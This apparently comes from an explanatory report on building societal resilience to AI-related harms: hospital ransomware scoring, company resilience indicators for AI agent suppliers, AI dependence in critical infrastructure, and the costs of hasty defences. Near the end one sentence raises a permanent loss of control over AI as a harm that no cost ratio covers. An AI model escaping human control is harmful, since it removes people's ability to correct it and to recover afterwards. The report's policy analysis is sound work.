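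Governments can test such a score before an AI catastrophe happens, because criminals already attack hospitals with ransomware. Researchers could check whether hospitals that score well lose fewer days of normal service and recover more of their records. If they do, the results would also give a rough price for each day saved, which governments need to set a budget. Otherwise, the score needs different indicators.

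*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It assesses what each company adds to or takes from a society's resilience, rather than how well the society could withstand AI. A popular product increases vulnerability because more people depend on it and suffer if it fails. A company can offset this with monitoring tools, help during incidents, limits on use in critical settings and public reports of what went wrong.

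Simons and colleagues designed the indicators partly in answer to a complaint that "resilience" lets technology companies shift the problem onto everyone else. They think the word could become an empty slogan, and scoring the companies puts some of the responsibility back on the companies. In their trial, they assessed Microsoft from its public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers a shutdown control, but an assessor would need records from real incidents to learn whether customers switch it on or whether it works in time.

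### Building resilience in early

So far, the hospital has mostly faced criminals who use AI. Another danger is that it could come to depend on AI itself. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) observe that energy grids, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI for their core work, and that AI in turn needs power, water and telecommunications. A failure could therefore spread in either direction. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be there to step in.

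Pendleton and colleagues want to apply the lessons of earlier technologies to AI in critical infrastructure now, before changes become too expensive for operators. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments and businesses to hold AI to the standards and practices that engineers already use to make critical systems resilient. They argue that the current wave of investment is large enough to cover the extra cost.

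The building figures give this argument some support. Building new American houses five feet above the river flood level returns about $5 for every $1 spent, while raising existing houses returns only $2. Earthquake protection is an exception, returning $13 per dollar for existing homes and $12 for new buildings, because some of the best improvements need only a strap and an hour's work.

By analogy, the case for acting early is strongest for measures that would be hard to add later. A water company that removes its manual controls and lets the trained staff go may need years to restore them. A limit on how many valves an AI agent can open in an hour is more like the strap on the water heater, because an engineer could add it next year. The analogy provides no cost estimate for either measure. Pendleton and colleagues argue for urgency because AI is spreading fast, and that spread may change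 which measures are cheap.

### When defences do damage

Benefit-cost ratios usually include the cost of installing a defence but not the harm it causes when it goes wrong. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press, the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

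That explanation covers one outage. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. But the risk isn't new. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

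In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a moderate standing defence saved $3 billion a year. If hospitals installed it so hastily that it caused a $5 billion outage once every ten years, the saving would fall to $2.5 billion a year, and the defence would still be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Testing each update first would prevent some outages but leave hospitals exposed for longer, so the right amount of testing depends on how quickly attackers exploit a published flaw. Updating a few machines first and keeping a way to reverse the change take less time than testing everything.

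Protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Hallegatte warns that dikes may lead people to disregard flood danger and can do more harm than good unless governments also control building behind them. Stronger schools have no such effect. The proposal to let a society's resilience determine how risky an open-weight AI model may be would build this problem into policy. Each improvement in hospital security would permit a more dangerous release, and some of the benefit taxpayers had paid for would go to developers instead.

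### Harms that a defence doesn't fit

In 2024 Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. Some of that preparation was still useful, since hospital beds and trained nurses help with any disease. Even a broad defence can miss part of the harm, as when backups restore records that an attacker has locked but can't make stolen records private again.

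Ratios from floods or earthquakes don't apply to a permanent loss of control over AI, because they all depend on people being there afterwards to rebuild.

Even for ordinary disasters, a defence may go untested for decades. The brewer Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening its plant in Van Nuys, California, shortly before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and the building institute says this saved $2 billion, or about $180 for every dollar spent. If the earthquake had come a century later, the same work might have looked like a waste. Neither result would have been a fair measure of the decision, so the institute estimates average losses across many buildings and possible earthquakes.

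Hospitals can test parts of their defences without waiting for an attack. Staff can disconnect a ward's computers for a night, work from paper and time how long it takes to restore the records from offline copies. They can repeat the exercise after buying a better backup system and compare the times. This would show how many hours of disruption the new system prevents in an attack of that kind, but not how often such attacks will happen.
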